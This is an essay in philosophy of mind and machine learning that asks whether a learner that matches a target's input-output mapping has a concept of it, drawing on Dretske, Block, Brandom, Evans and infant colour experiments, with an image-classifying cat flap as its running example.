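# Perception versus conceptualisation: does learning a target's input-output mapping amount to having a concept of it?

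## The question and its terms

A person, an animal or a computer program (the learner) can learn to give the same outputs as something else (the target) for the same inputs. The pairing of each input with the target's output is the input-output mapping. For example, a child learns to say "cat" where adults would, and a program learns to return the sum of any two numbers or to name the product that a particular customer will buy next. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a learner that has the mapping has thereby formed a concept of the target, or only responds to it correctly.

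Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object has fallen after a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a lookup table, a stored list of inputs (times) and their outputs (observed distances) with no rule connecting them. On one test, it returns the right distance for 83% of the inputs. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. The formula ignores air resistance, and EQUATION gets only 76% of the same inputs right.

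The University of Arizona hosts a table like LOOK-UP's, taken from research on delayed parachute jumps published in 1942, which lists how far people fell against the time in seconds. So in this example the falling object is a skydiver, and LOOK-UP has one entry for every whole second.

After 1 second, EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 1² = 4.9 metres, which agrees with LOOK-UP because air has hardly slowed the skydiver yet. After 12 seconds, EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 144, or about 706 metres, which is far too high. The Free Fall Research Page's *Falling Math* gives a little under 1,500 feet, roughly 450 metres, for a 170-pound person, who by then is falling at a steady 120 miles per hour or so. A LOOK-UP entry near 450 metres would be much more accurate. EQUATION does better at 2.5 seconds, where it gives 30.6 metres, about one metre too many because it ignores drag, while LOOK-UP has no entry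 for that time.

Chen and colleagues describe two scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, who accept all of these figures but disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark holds that test performance is at least part of understanding, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence of understanding and prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the distances come about.

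More careful scoring would not settle this, because the percentages depend on the test as much as on the programs. LOOK-UP would score zero instead of 83% on a test made up entirely of half-seconds, and EQUATION would do about as badly on a test of long falls at whole seconds. We can infer only a minimum overlap from the scores: both programs are right on at least 59 of every 100 inputs (83 + 76 − 100).

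### Outputs, rule and mechanism

EQUATION has a rule that produces the outputs LOOK-UP stores. Logicians have an old distinction for this, which Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, describes as the difference between a concept's extent, the set of objects it applies to, and its intent, the set of properties that defines it. The extent (more often "extension") of *human* includes Socrates and Caesar, while its intent includes being rational and walking on two legs. For a function such as distance fallen, the extension is the complete set of input-output pairs, of which LOOK-UP holds a finite part.

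Different rules can produce the same outputs. Galileo noticed that the distances a falling body covers in successive seconds are in proportion to the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on. A learner could therefore find the distance fallen after 3 seconds by adding the first three odd numbers and multiplying by 4.9, which gives 9 × 4.9 = 44.1 metres. Squaring the 3 and multiplying by 4.9 gives the same result. The two rules agree for every whole number of seconds, but only the squaring rule gives an answer for 2.5 seconds, because the other rule requires a whole number of terms to add.

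The rule may have a mechanism behind it, meaning whatever in the target makes the rule hold. Galileo had the rule for falling bodies without the mechanism, and he was open about it. A post to the Phys-L physics mailing list, *2 +- 1 new sciences*, quotes the passage from his *Two New Sciences* (1638) in which he puts off the question of why falling bodies accelerate and settles for the statement that "in equal times, equal additions of speed are made". The formula follows from that statement alone, without reference to a cause. If a body starts from rest and gains speed at a constant rate g, then after time t its speed is g × t. Its average speed over the fall is half of that, and multiplying the average speed by the time gives the distance fallen, 0.5 × g × t².

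Newton explained why all bodies fall alike. The Earth pulls on a body with a force proportional to the body's mass, and the same mass resists being accelerated, so the mass cancels. Someone who understands this also knows what would change the rule for how far a body falls in a given time. On the Moon, g is about 1.63 m/s², so a dropped hammer falls 3.3 metres in two seconds, compared with 19.6 on Earth. A program that multiplies t² by a fixed 4.9 gives the same outputs on Earth as one that first works out g from the mass and radius of the planet or moon, but on the Moon its answers are six times too large.

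It isn't obvious which of these EQUATION resembles. Chen and colleagues credit it with an explicit representation of how distance depends on time, which seems right. They also describe it as deriving the distance from Newtonian laws, which overstates what it does if it only multiplies three numbers. It has the rule, and because g is a separate quantity in the formula, that term could represent one part of the mechanism.

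The line between rule and mechanism also depends on the level of explanation. Drawing on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, Chen and colleagues note that, on one view, a model of the planets containing Newton's laws of motion is deeper than a model with only Kepler's laws, since Kepler's follow from Newton's. But Newton's law of gravitation is itself a rule about how strongly masses attract, and it doesn't explain why they attract. A judge who asks whether a learner has "the mechanism" therefore has to specify which level of explanation is required.

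### Two uses of the word "concept"

In learning theory, a branch of computer science, a concept is a function that sorts inputs into members and non-members. Stover, in *Concept*, writes it as c: X → {0,1}, where X is the set of possible inputs, 1 marks members and 0 marks non-members. The usage goes back at least to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which counts a concept as learned once the learner has arrived at a program for recognising it without being given that program. A blunter version, from the online forum LessWrong, is that a neural network that reliably tells pictures of cats from other pictures has learned the "picture of a cat" concept.

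*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives an example of how little this requires. The concept is "medium build", defined for men as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0", which is a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The learner sees randomly chosen men, each labelled as medium build or not, and keeps four numbers: the smallest and largest weight and the smallest and largest height among the positive examples. It then guesses the rectangle with those bounds.

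The guess always lies inside the true rectangle, so it can only misclassify men who fall between the two. Blumer and colleagues define the error as the probability that the guess and the true concept disagree about a randomly drawn man. They prove that (4/ε) × ln(4/δ) examples are enough to keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of heights and weights. For an error of 5% and a confidence of 95%, that is 351 men.

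This definition settles the question by identifying the concept with the mapping, so any learner that has the mapping has the concept.

Philosophers and psychologists mostly mean something else by "concept". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) introduces concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, then reports a long dispute over whether they are mental representations, abilities or abstract meanings. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) describes them as elements of deliberate thought that a thinker can recombine. Someone who thinks that birds fly can use the same concept of birds to think that birds have feathers. Sorting things correctly is not enough to have a concept in this sense. English speakers hear a sharp difference between /r/ and /l/, but Shea points out that a listener can hear /r/ without having any representation of it that they could use in deliberate thought.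 That sorting belongs to perception, meaning the registering and sorting of what is present to the senses or, for a program, of its current input.

Usage varies even on this side. According to Shea, researchers who ask whether an animal has a "concept" often want to know whether its behaviour generalises across a whole category, which is closer to the learning theorist's question. Britton's dissertation distinguishes philosophers' concepts, which make it possible to represent the world in thought, from psychologists' concepts, which guide practical tasks such as categorising. The logician Gottlob Frege used "concept" for what a predicate refers to, which is also closer to Valiant's usage than to Shea's.

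Part of the dispute is about the word "concept". A computer scientist who says that a network has learned the concept *cat* and a philosopher who denies it may agree on every fact about the network. They could settle that part of the dispute by using "concept₁" for the sorting function and "concept₂" for the component of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against stopping there, because the same method could make any dispute look verbal. One could use "human₁" for humans as evolutionary biology describes them and "human₂" for humans as creationists do, and then say that evolutionary biologists and creationists disagree only about a word.

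The subscripts do not settle whether a learner that acquires concept₁ also acquires concept₂. Suppose the medium-build learner has found the rectangle almost exactly after seeing 351 men. The rectangle's weight range is 35 pounds wide, so no man of medium build can gain 40 pounds and still be of medium build. A person with the concept can work this out without looking at anyone. The program holds the numbers that imply it, but can only take a height and a weight and return yes or no. Somebody else would have to think of the question, enter the cases and notice the pattern. The program has this limitation however the word "concept" is used, but whether it therefore lacks the concept depends on the standard for having one.

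Chen and colleagues write about understanding, which is broader than having a concept and comes in degrees. But their two programs raise the same difficulty, and most of their distinctions also apply to having a concept.

### Kinds of target

What a learner could be missing depends on what it is learning about. The target may be a category, a function or a system.

Each input either belongs to a category, such as cats, or does not. The category's extension is the set of all cats, and a rule for it might use whiskers, ears and gait. Cats are also alike for biological reasons beyond these features, and people's judgements reflect this. Shea cites findings that children count an animal born a skunk as a skunk even after it has come to look and behave like a cat. Some categories, such as medium build, are conventions with no such basis, so a learner with the right rectangle has missed no hidden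 fact about what unites the members.

A function, such as addition, gives a value for each input. Addition has infinitely many input-output pairs, so no finite table can hold them all, and there is no physical mechanism behind the rule. A learner who has learned this mapping could still not know much about it, such as the fact that subtraction undoes addition.

A system has states that change over time, and an observer sees only some of their effects. For planets in orbit, the outputs might be their positions in the night sky. A learner can predict those positions very well without representing any force, which is roughly what astronomers did before Newton. A person making choices is also a system in this sense, and the observer sees the choices but not what produced them. Outputs, rule and mechanism differ most in systems, and matching the outputs is most easily mistaken there for learning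 the rule or mechanism.

The same object can be more than one kind of target. We treat a falling body as a function when we ask how far it has fallen after t seconds, and as a system when we ask what is acting on it. Our judgement of a learner can change with the question. Chen and colleagues observe that if LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, the table has a fair claim to understanding a narrow target, which is how far particular objects fell in particular conditions, including the effects of air. It would be too generous to credit the table with understanding gravity.

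### Evidence and what having a concept consists in

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about whether matching a target's outputs is what having a concept of it consists in, or only evidence of having the concept. If it is what having the concept consists in, a program that matches the outputs well enough has the concept, even if it turns out to contain a lookup table. If the match is only evidence, discovering the lookup table can undermine that evidence. Similarly, a thermometer reading of 39 degrees is evidence of an infection, not the infection itself, so learning that the patient had been drinking hot tea can undermine it.

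Chen and colleagues point out that someone who cares only about performance, as Dr Benchmark does, can still rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP without looking inside either program, by counting performance at times the table doesn't contain. The disagreement is therefore about more than which program is better. Two judges may both choose EQUATION, one because of what it can do and the other because of how it does it, and they will disagree again about the next learner.

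Evidence about a learner's internal structure may also fail to settle whether the learner has a concept. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes information corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies the law. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands it.

How strongly a test score indicates understanding depends on who earned it. A high mark in the bar exam is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because people who earn that mark usually have relevant knowledge and experience. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, scored in the top 10%. It had no legal experience, and may have lacked the ability to generalise that a high mark indicates in humans. Scientists have long studied whether animals, infants and patients with brain injuries have concepts, and their methods can also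 be used on machines. But the abstract of a January 2026 talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. A score that is good evidence that a child has a concept may therefore not be good evidence that a program has it.

When judging a real case, it is best to decide first what having a concept of the target would consist in, because otherwise the standard tends to shift towards whatever the learner is good at. The next step is to measure how well the learner's outputs match the target's, and then to test it beyond the cases and questions it learned from, where a memorised table and a rule would give different results. After that, it is worth looking inside the learner for a representation of the target and checking that the learner uses it. The last step is to weigh all the evidence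 together, since each kind can mislead in its own way and the results may disagree.

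## Where perceiving ends and conceiving begins

A learner that responds correctly to something but has no concept of it may still perceive it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about where perceiving ends and conceiving begins, and the disagreement matters most for learners that only sort the things presented to them.

An image classifier is a learner of this kind. Suppose a program takes in a photograph as 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each) and returns "cat" or "not cat". It computes the label with a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure has adjusted those numbers, one photograph at a time, to bring the program's output closer to the labels that people gave. When the program labels a new photograph "cat", it is right 97 times in 100. A household connects it to a camera on a cat flap, and the flap unlocks whenever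 the label is "cat".

Immanuel Kant held in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that knowledge needs both intuitions, which present particular objects to us, and concepts, which bring those objects under rules. He wrote: "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind." The concept of a dog, in his example, is a rule by which the imagination can outline a four-footed animal in general, without copying any particular dog.

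The pixel grid could count as the classifier's intuition in Kant's sense, since it presents a particular scene. It is harder to tell whether the network brings that scene under a rule. Its behaviour conforms to a rule, but so does a falling stone's, and Kant distinguished things that merely conform to a law from beings that act on their idea of one. His distinction doesn't settle what a learner must do with a rule to count as using a concept.

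### Classifying by losing information

Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, proposed a more exact test. A signal carries the information that something is F in digital form if it carries no information about that thing beyond what being F implies, and in analog form if it also carries more specific information about it. Telling someone that a cup has coffee in it conveys this in digital form, while a photograph of the cup conveys it in analog form because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what shape the cup is. A photograph is analog in Dretske's sense even if it comes from a digital camera.

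Dretske holds that perception delivers information in analog form, and that conceiving begins when a system extracts one piece of it and discards the rest. His example is a speedometer that can register 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 mph, so its reading carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The speedometer feeds a device with four tones, which tell a novice driver when to change gear. The third tone sounds from 25 to 49 mph, so it narrows 100 possibilities to 25 and carries log₂ (100/25) = 2 bits. The device discards the difference between 32 and 43 mph, and so treats the two speeds as the same.

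The classifier seems to do this. A photograph carries the information that there is a cat, along with the colour of its fur and the sofa it is lying on, but the label keeps only the information that there is a cat. If half the photographs show cats, the label carries at most one bit.

Losing information can't be enough, though. Dretske dismisses programs that match a picture exactly to a stored template and give each template its own label, because they discard no information. A lookup table that stores 10,000 photographs of cats and returns "cat" for each one does discard the differences between them but, like LOOK-UP at 2.5 seconds, it has no entry for a new photograph of a cat.

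Error raises another difficulty. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) says that a signal carries the information that something is F only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is F is 1. In his example, someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, however good the odds are. A lower threshold would also let information be lost as it passes from one signal to another, since two steps that are each 91% reliable may be only about 83% reliable together. By this standard, a "cat" label that is wrong 3 times in 100 doesn't carry the information that there is a cat.

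### How a label can be false

Dretske needs an account of error anyway, because on that definition false information isn't a kind of information, "any more than a decoy duck is a kind of duck". But people have false beliefs, so beliefs must get their content in some way other than by carrying information on each occasion.

Dretske's answer is learning. The speedometer and its tones can't change which speeds they group together, whereas a child who learns to recognise daffodils changes how she codes what she sees. She may have better eyesight than her teacher and already take in plenty of information about daffodils, but she has to learn to extract the fact that they are daffodils and use it to modify what she does. Dretske identifies concepts with types of internal structure that have acquired the role of carrying information through this kind of learning. If such a structure later occurs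 when the thing it was developed to indicate is absent, the result is a false belief.

The cat-flap program appears to meet these conditions too. Training changed how it codes photographs, its label controls a lock, and we can call the label false when a fox triggers it at dusk.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, objected to this use of learning. If a fox had turned up during training, it would have set off the same response, so the content could equally be "cat, or fox at dusk", which would make the label true. A fair reply for a classifier is that people would have marked that label as wrong and the training procedure would have adjusted the network. But then the standard of correctness comes from the people who supplied the labels. A person who mistakes a fox for a cat can discover the mistake by hearing it bark, while the program has no way to check its label. The classifier has a good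 claim to a simple concept of a cat under Dretske's conditions, which require little of a concept.

### More shades than concepts

In 1982, Gareth Evans argued that perception can represent things the perceiver has no concepts for. Philosophers call such content nonconceptual. The best-known argument for it, which Christopher Peacocke developed further, is about how finely we perceive. Most people can tell hundreds of colours apart but have concepts for a few dozen at most. Two paint samples can therefore look different to someone who would apply the same concept to both, so that concept can't explain the difference in how they look.

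John McDowell is the philosopher best known for resisting this. The reply usually credited to him is that anyone who sees a shade can think of it as "that shade", which is exactly as specific as the experience. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, points out that McDowell's own version depends on recognitional concepts, which are abilities to recognise the shade again. But memory for shades is coarser than perception of them, and much of the detail fades within half a second. Two shades that look different side by side may be impossible to tell apart a moment later, so one recognitional concept would cover both.

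Thinking of a shade simply as "that" avoids the problem with memory. But it seems we can do this only because we already see the shade, so the seeing would come first. Combining coarse concepts into finer ones doesn't help much either. Someone could think of a shade as 30% closer to blue than to green, but people and animals without the concept of a percentage can still see colours.

The classifier has a similar mismatch. Three 8-bit values allow a pixel 16,777,216 colours, but the program has only two labels. This is a reason to treat much of what happens before the label as nonconceptual, but it doesn't show whether the label is conceptual. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* (Green, 2024) makes the same point about people. The mismatch argument threatens the view that all perception involves concepts, but not the weaker view that we need concepts only to perceive things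 as belonging to categories, such as red things or dogs.

### Colour categories in infants

Block tries to refute the weaker view as well. He holds that perception is never conceptual and is by nature iconic, which means roughly that it represents things as a picture does. Like Shea, he reserves "concept" for what we think and reason with. The wavelength of light changes smoothly across a rainbow, but we see bands, so vision itself seems to impose categories. Adults also have concepts of red and green, so it is hard to tell whether those concepts produce the bands. Block therefore turns to infants between 6 and 11 months old.

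There is good evidence that infants of this age and younger respond to colour by category. When researchers show infants a coloured disc on a background of a different colour, the infants look at the disc sooner if the two colours lie on opposite sides of a category boundary, such as the one between blue and green, than if they are two greens that differ by roughly as much. Researchers also show infants one colour until they lose interest, then present a new one beside it. Anna Franklin and her colleagues used this method to map five colour categories in infants aged 4 to 6 months, and most of the boundaries fall close to those common in the world's languages.

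The same infants make little use of colour. Teresa Wilcox showed infants an object that went behind a screen barely wide enough to hide it, and a different object came out the other side. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. At 4.5 months they looked longer when a box seemed to turn into a ball, and at 7.5 months when a duck seemed to turn into a truck. They didn't react when a red ball seemed to turn green until they were 11.5 months old.

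In an experiment by Polly Tremoulet and colleagues, two objects came out from behind a screen and went back, one at a time, and the researchers then raised the screen. Twelve-month-old infants looked longer if the shape of one object had changed, but not if its colour had. To respond to the change in shape, they had to remember the first object for about four seconds. The brief after-image that perception leaves doesn't last that long, so Block infers that the infants were using working memory, the store that reasoning draws on.

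Younger infants can learn to use colour. Wilcox and her colleagues showed them a red cup that poured salt and a green cup that pounded a peg. After two demonstrations at 9.5 months, or three at 7.5 months, infants looked longer when a red ball turned green. Block thinks that the training got them to notice colour, and that they had been perceiving colour categories all along without any concept of them.

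Green disputes both halves of this. Infants could be sensitive to colour categories without representing any. Suppose vision is biased towards certain typical shades, so that near the boundary between blue and green, blues look slightly bluer than they are and greens look greener. A blue and a green from either side of the boundary would then look further apart than they are, which would produce the eye-movement results even though nothing in the infant's visual system represented blue in general.

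Green's other objection is that the experiments may have used dull colour changes and striking shape changes. Zsuzsa Kaldy and Erik Blaser first found a colour difference and a shape difference that drew 9-month-olds' first glances equally often. They then hid an object behind a screen for two seconds and revealed it, sometimes with its colour or shape changed. Without any training, infants looked longer at both kinds of change, and they kept reacting to colour changes over more trials than to shape changes.

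This result is hard to reconcile with Block's claim that infants under 11 months don't normally use colour in forming expectations, but it doesn't show that they have colour concepts. An infant could react to a yellow object that comes back red by comparing it with a remembered shade, without having a category for either colour. Green openly assumes that such expectations are conceptual. The infant experiments therefore don't settle the matter. Block's simpler example, from speech sounds, works in the same way as Shea's example of /r/ and /l/.

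Green's first objection doesn't apply to the classifier, because its output stands for a category and carries no more specific information. For Block, whether the output is a concept would depend on what it is used for. A label used only to operate a lock has no function in reasoning, so it wouldn't be a concept in his sense, although he is less certain about how his claims apply to robots than to animals.

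### Concepts inside perception

Jake Quilty-Dunn thinks that some of the representations perception produces are already conceptual, and that we can tell which ones by examining their format. The sentence "This is a fish" has one part that picks out an individual and another that attributes a property to it. In a painting of a fish, the same patch of paint does both. Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, argues that the representations we use to track objects visually have separate parts for these two functions, as the sentence does.

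Some of his evidence comes from experiments in which the word "hammer" appears on one of several objects on a screen. People are then better at identifying a picture of a hammer on that same object. A picture of a hammer likewise helps people identify the sound of one. If this were mere association, the word "nail" should also help people identify a hammer, but researchers found no such benefit. The visual system seems to have attached to the object a representation of hammers that doesn't depend on how they look or sound.

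In another experiment, viewers saw a row of pictures and then the same row one place further along. They could see this either as the whole row shifting or as the rear picture leaping over the rest. They saw a leap more often when the pictures were frogs facing forwards than when the frogs faced backwards. When triangles replaced the frogs, their direction made no difference, but crude line drawings of frogs also produced the effect. The category *frog* apparently affected which motion people saw.

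Block objects to related evidence about what people retain when they move their eyes. People can briefly hold about ten letters from a glimpsed array of twelve, but they retain only about a third as many after an eye movement, which matches the usual working memory limit of three or four items. If the letters are held in working memory, a sentence-like format found in what people retain needn't belong to perception. The same objection may apply to the hammer results, because viewers have to retain the first word or picture.

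Quilty-Dunn holds that having a concept is a matter of storing the right kind of symbol, and that a creature could store one without being able to reason with it. He therefore rejects Evans's Generality Constraint, on which having concepts requires being able to recombine them freely. This seems to make it easier for programs to have concepts, but the classifier may still lack them. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the output "cat" is correct but doesn't attach the property of being a cat to one animal rather than the other. A program that drew a labelled box around each animal would come closer. Researchers would have to look inside either network to find out whether it represents the animal and the property separately.

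In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal revive Kant's two ingredients and argue that whether perception needs one or both depends on the kind of property perceived. On their view, we perceive low-level properties, such as colours and shapes, through mental qualities alone, which are defined by their role in telling stimuli apart. To perceive high-level properties, such as being a dog, we also need the same kind of conceptual content that we think with, because no sense can by itself represent a dog as a dog.

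Even if seeing a cat as a cat takes a concept, a system could sort cats correctly without having that concept. A network could label them using low-level properties, such as fur texture and the outline of ears, without representing them as cats.

### What things look like and what they are

Weiskopf's *Observational concepts* discusses a case that shows how much perceiving can differ from conceiving. Uncles have no common look, but if all the uncles in a crowded room agree to raise their hands, anyone who can spot a raised hand can sort them perfectly. The philosopher Jesse Prinz accepts that an observer who thinks "uncle" on seeing the hands would be perceiving that the men are uncles. Weiskopf thinks this stretches perception too far. A raised-hand detector would sort the people just as this observer does, without representing anything about brothers, sisters or their children.

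The psychologist Jean Mandler draws the line between perceiving and conceiving in a similar place. Infants can use appearance to form a category of cats that excludes birds and dogs. For Mandler, a conceptual category is about what things are, and it determines which new facts about one member an infant extends to the others. Infants who can see that cats and dogs differ may at first conceive of both simply as things that move themselves and interact with their surroundings.

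Mandler and Laraine McDonough tested this by having infants between 9 and 14 months old imitate simple events with small models. In one event, an experimenter gave a toy dog a drink from a cup, then handed the infant the cup with another animal and a vehicle. The infants tended to give the drink to the animal, even when it was a fish or an aardvark. After seeing someone start a toy car with a key, they also used the key on forklifts and aeroplanes. A test that only recorded where infants looked couldn't have shown what they expected animals to do. Mandler warns that even looking at objects and examining them by hand don't produce the same data.

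An infant could still be relying on appearance. David Rakison and George Butterworth proposed that infants sort toys by parts such as legs and wheels. Fish have no legs, which is evidence against the simplest version of this proposal, but infants could go by a toy fish's eyes and mouth instead. The experiment is better evidence that infants use the category to decide what an animal can do than that they rely on more than how animals look.

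A concept may need only perceptual information. Weiskopf, in *First thoughts*, argues that looks often serve as information about kinds. He knows little more about precious stones than how they look, but he can still sometimes judge that a stone is agate and not jade. An infant can also see that something moves by itself. He concludes that a representation becomes a concept through the inferences it supports, whatever information it contains. Elsewhere Weiskopf adds that a concept must be available for planning or reasoning when its object isn't in view. The cat-flap program can't use its category to make inferences or when no cat is in view. If we established that one cat likes to drink from the tap, the program couldn't extend this to the next cat, and it couldn't produce the label with the camera switched off.

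### Whether sorting is already conceiving

Eric Mandelbaum, who defends concepts in perception, defines the dispute by when categorising happens. In Green's quotation of him, conceptualists think it happens within perception and nonconceptualists think it happens afterwards. On this definition, both sides assume that whatever categorises uses concepts. Dretske largely agrees, although he also requires learning. Block and Mandler disagree, since both recognise categories that belong to perception alone.

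Block gives the example of a solitary wasp that picks out its prey, tracks it, stings it and stores it in a burrow. The wasp is so inflexible that it will repeat one step of the routine 40 times if something keeps interrupting it. Someone who defines concepts by behaviour could credit the wasp with a concept of prey because it sorts prey from everything else. For anyone else, sorting inputs into categories isn't enough for a learner to have a concept, whether the learner is a wasp, a pigeon trained on photographs or the program in the cat flap. To credit the program with a concept of cats, they would need to find something else that it does with the category.

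## Choosing a standard for having a concept

Some philosophers think that a learner has a concept if it can sort things correctly. Others also require the learner to know what follows from belonging to the category, to combine the category with others, to store it in a reusable form, or to have a model of the target. A learner can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Another reason to choose the standard before testing is that people with different standards can draw opposite conclusions from the same score. A company might find that a program labels eczema correctly in photographs of skin 97 times in 100, and announce that the program has the concept of eczema. A doctor who expected the program to know that eczema isn't contagious could conclude that it lacks the concept.

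The standards differ most on whether a learner with a bare mapping has the concept. Such a learner gives the target's output for nearly every input it receives but has no other use for that output. The cat-flap program is close to being such a learner, since it uses its label only to unlock a door.

### Sorting and responding correctly

The least demanding standard treats a concept as an ability. A learner has the concept of a cat if it can reliably tell cats from other things and respond to them as the target does.

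We often credit people with concepts on this basis. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the example of a child who correctly sorts unfamiliar pets into dogs and cats. She plausibly understands something about cats, even if she can't say how she tells them from dogs. The standard also lets us test infants, pigeons and programs in the same way, without first settling what their inner lives are like. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) starts from a standard of this kind because such a standard doesn't assume that a network has mental states or consciousness.

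If having a concept requires only an input-output mapping that extends to new cases, the cat-flap program would have the concept of a cat, while LOOK-UP could only give distances for the times in its table.

The main objection is that sorting can't distinguish between concepts that apply to the same things. Philosophers' standard example is that every animal with a heart also has kidneys. A program that picks out all of these animals could have the concept of an animal with a heart, the concept of an animal with kidneys, or neither. Räz describes a similar problem with a network that learned to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars. Researchers found a unit that responded most strongly to the parts of a picture showing an aeroplane, although aeroplanes weren't among the classes the network had to predict. They concluded that the network had learned the concept *airplane*. But Räz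 points out that where people see a plane, the network may only be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

A defender of the ability standard can reply that the ability covers possible cases as well as actual ones. We could show the network shiny tubes that aren't planes, or ask what it would do with an animal that had a heart and no kidneys. This helps only with the differences that somebody thinks to test. Räz adds that grasping a concept's meaning, beyond its extension, includes representing some of its inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Anyone who adds this requirement to the ability has adopted a more demanding standard.

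### Knowing what follows

Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, imagines a wand that lights up only when someone points it at something "grivey". The owner can discover that cats and doorknobs are grivey and dogs and window shades are not. He can apply the word without error and still have no idea what he has found out about the cat.

Robert Brandom takes his diagnosis from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished describing a thing from merely labelling it. A word describes only if something follows from applying it. For example, if the boxes in an attic have red, yellow and green stickers, we learn what the red stickers mean when we learn that the owner wants to throw out the boxes that have them. According to Brandom, a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red would not have the concept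 *red*, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that a red thing can't be green all over. A claim's inferential role is the role it plays in reasoning, including what supports it, what it supports and what it rules out.

The best argument for this standard is that it explains what is missing when the sorting can't be faulted. Neither more accuracy nor learning, which Dretske's account relied on, would help the owner of the wand. Brandom says that a learner doesn't get from labelling to describing just because it was trained to respond as it does, or because it can recognise complicated combinations of features. Those facts concern how the learner arrives at a label, and he is asking what it can do after applying one.

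A bare mapping therefore fails this standard, even when its output triggers an action. Brandom counts practical consequences as inferential, and the cat-flap program does unlock the door, but *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* classes a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the room gets cold with the parrot, as lacking concepts. One difference is that a concept user can combine classifications. In Brandom's example, someone who knows that the thing in her hand is a raspberry and that it is red can conclude that it is ripe, which neither fact would tell her alone, and then eat it. In the cat-flap program, the label "cat" always has the same single effect on the lock, whatever else is true.

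It is much harder to say which inferences a learner must be able to make. Brandom asks for "at least some" of them. If a learner needed all of them, a vet and a cat owner would have different concepts of a cat, because the vet can infer far more from something being a cat. If a learner needs only some, the obvious candidates, such as those based on a definition, don't work well. The philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who thinks that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is wrong about something that a dictionary might include in the definition. Yet he seems to have a false belief about arthritis, which he couldn't have without the concept.

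The usual reply is that no single inference is required, but a learner has to make enough of them. "Enough" is vague, though a judge can make it less so by listing in advance the inferences that matter for the purpose. For the skin program, the list might include that eczema isn't contagious and that it often itches.

Another objection is that infants and animals seem to have concepts without being able to give reasons. Brandom is happy for others to call a label a kind of concept, for the sake of infants, animals or "even some relatively complex computer programs", as long as they don't then treat the learner as if it knew what follows from applying the label. Some infants may do more than label, since those who gave a toy fish a drink after seeing a dog have one were at least drawing a practical conclusion about what animals do.

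### Recombining what one can think

Brandom thinks that nobody can have just one concept, because grasping a concept involves grasping its relations to others. Gareth Evans reached a related conclusion by considering how thoughts are structured. According to his Generality Constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F.

Suppose a girl thinks that Tibbles is hungry and that Rex is asleep. Evans would say that the first thought draws on two abilities, thinking about Tibbles and knowing what it is for something to be hungry. If these abilities are separate, she should also be able to think that Rex is hungry. If she couldn't, we would suspect that she had learned "Tibbles is hungry" as a single response. The constraint also explains how people can form many thoughts from few concepts. Someone with concepts of ten animals and ten properties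 has 20 concepts and can form 100 thoughts, which she would otherwise have to learn one by one.

The cat-flap program fails because it has one label and no way to represent a particular cat. A program that reported both the animal and its colour might correctly report its first black dog even if its training photographs showed only black cats and white dogs. Elisabeth Camp, a philosopher of mind and language, regards this as a weak way of meeting the constraint, because the program forms the new combination only in response to something in front of it. A learner meets the constraint more strongly if it can consider whether the neighbours' dog is black when no dog is in view, and can then put the thought to use.

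The constraint may also be too strict. Some people who can think that Caesar was a general and that seven is a prime number would say they cannot make sense of the thought that Caesar is a prime number. Evans exempted such combinations. Others reply that we can draw valid inferences from the sentence, for instance that Caesar is divisible only by himself and one. We use inferences of this sort to understand metaphors, such as Macbeth's remark that life is "but a walking shadow".

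*The generality of particular thought* rejects two arguments for the strong version of the constraint and offers a new one for a weaker version. The claim it discusses is already restricted to a "reasonable range" of things and properties. This restricted claim still excludes the parrot, and it allows for an animal that can recombine what it knows about food and places but little else. The result of a test then includes the range over which the constraint is met. A judge who finds that a program can combine any of 12 colours with any of 30 animals has learned something definite, whether or not the program could also think about Caesar.

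### A representation that the learner can reuse

The Generality Constraint is about the range of thoughts that a learner can have. Someone who believes that concepts are mental representations also cares how the learner has those thoughts, and requires it to use a single internal item each time it thinks about the same thing. A table of 100 sentences would cover every combination of ten animals and ten properties, but no part of it would stand for an individual animal such as Tibbles.

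In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) explains what recombinable elements of thought are good for. The inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" would work just as well if we replaced sparrows with robins and flying with singing. But it works only if "sparrow" stands for the same thing in both premises, which is a reason to want one reusable element for sparrows.

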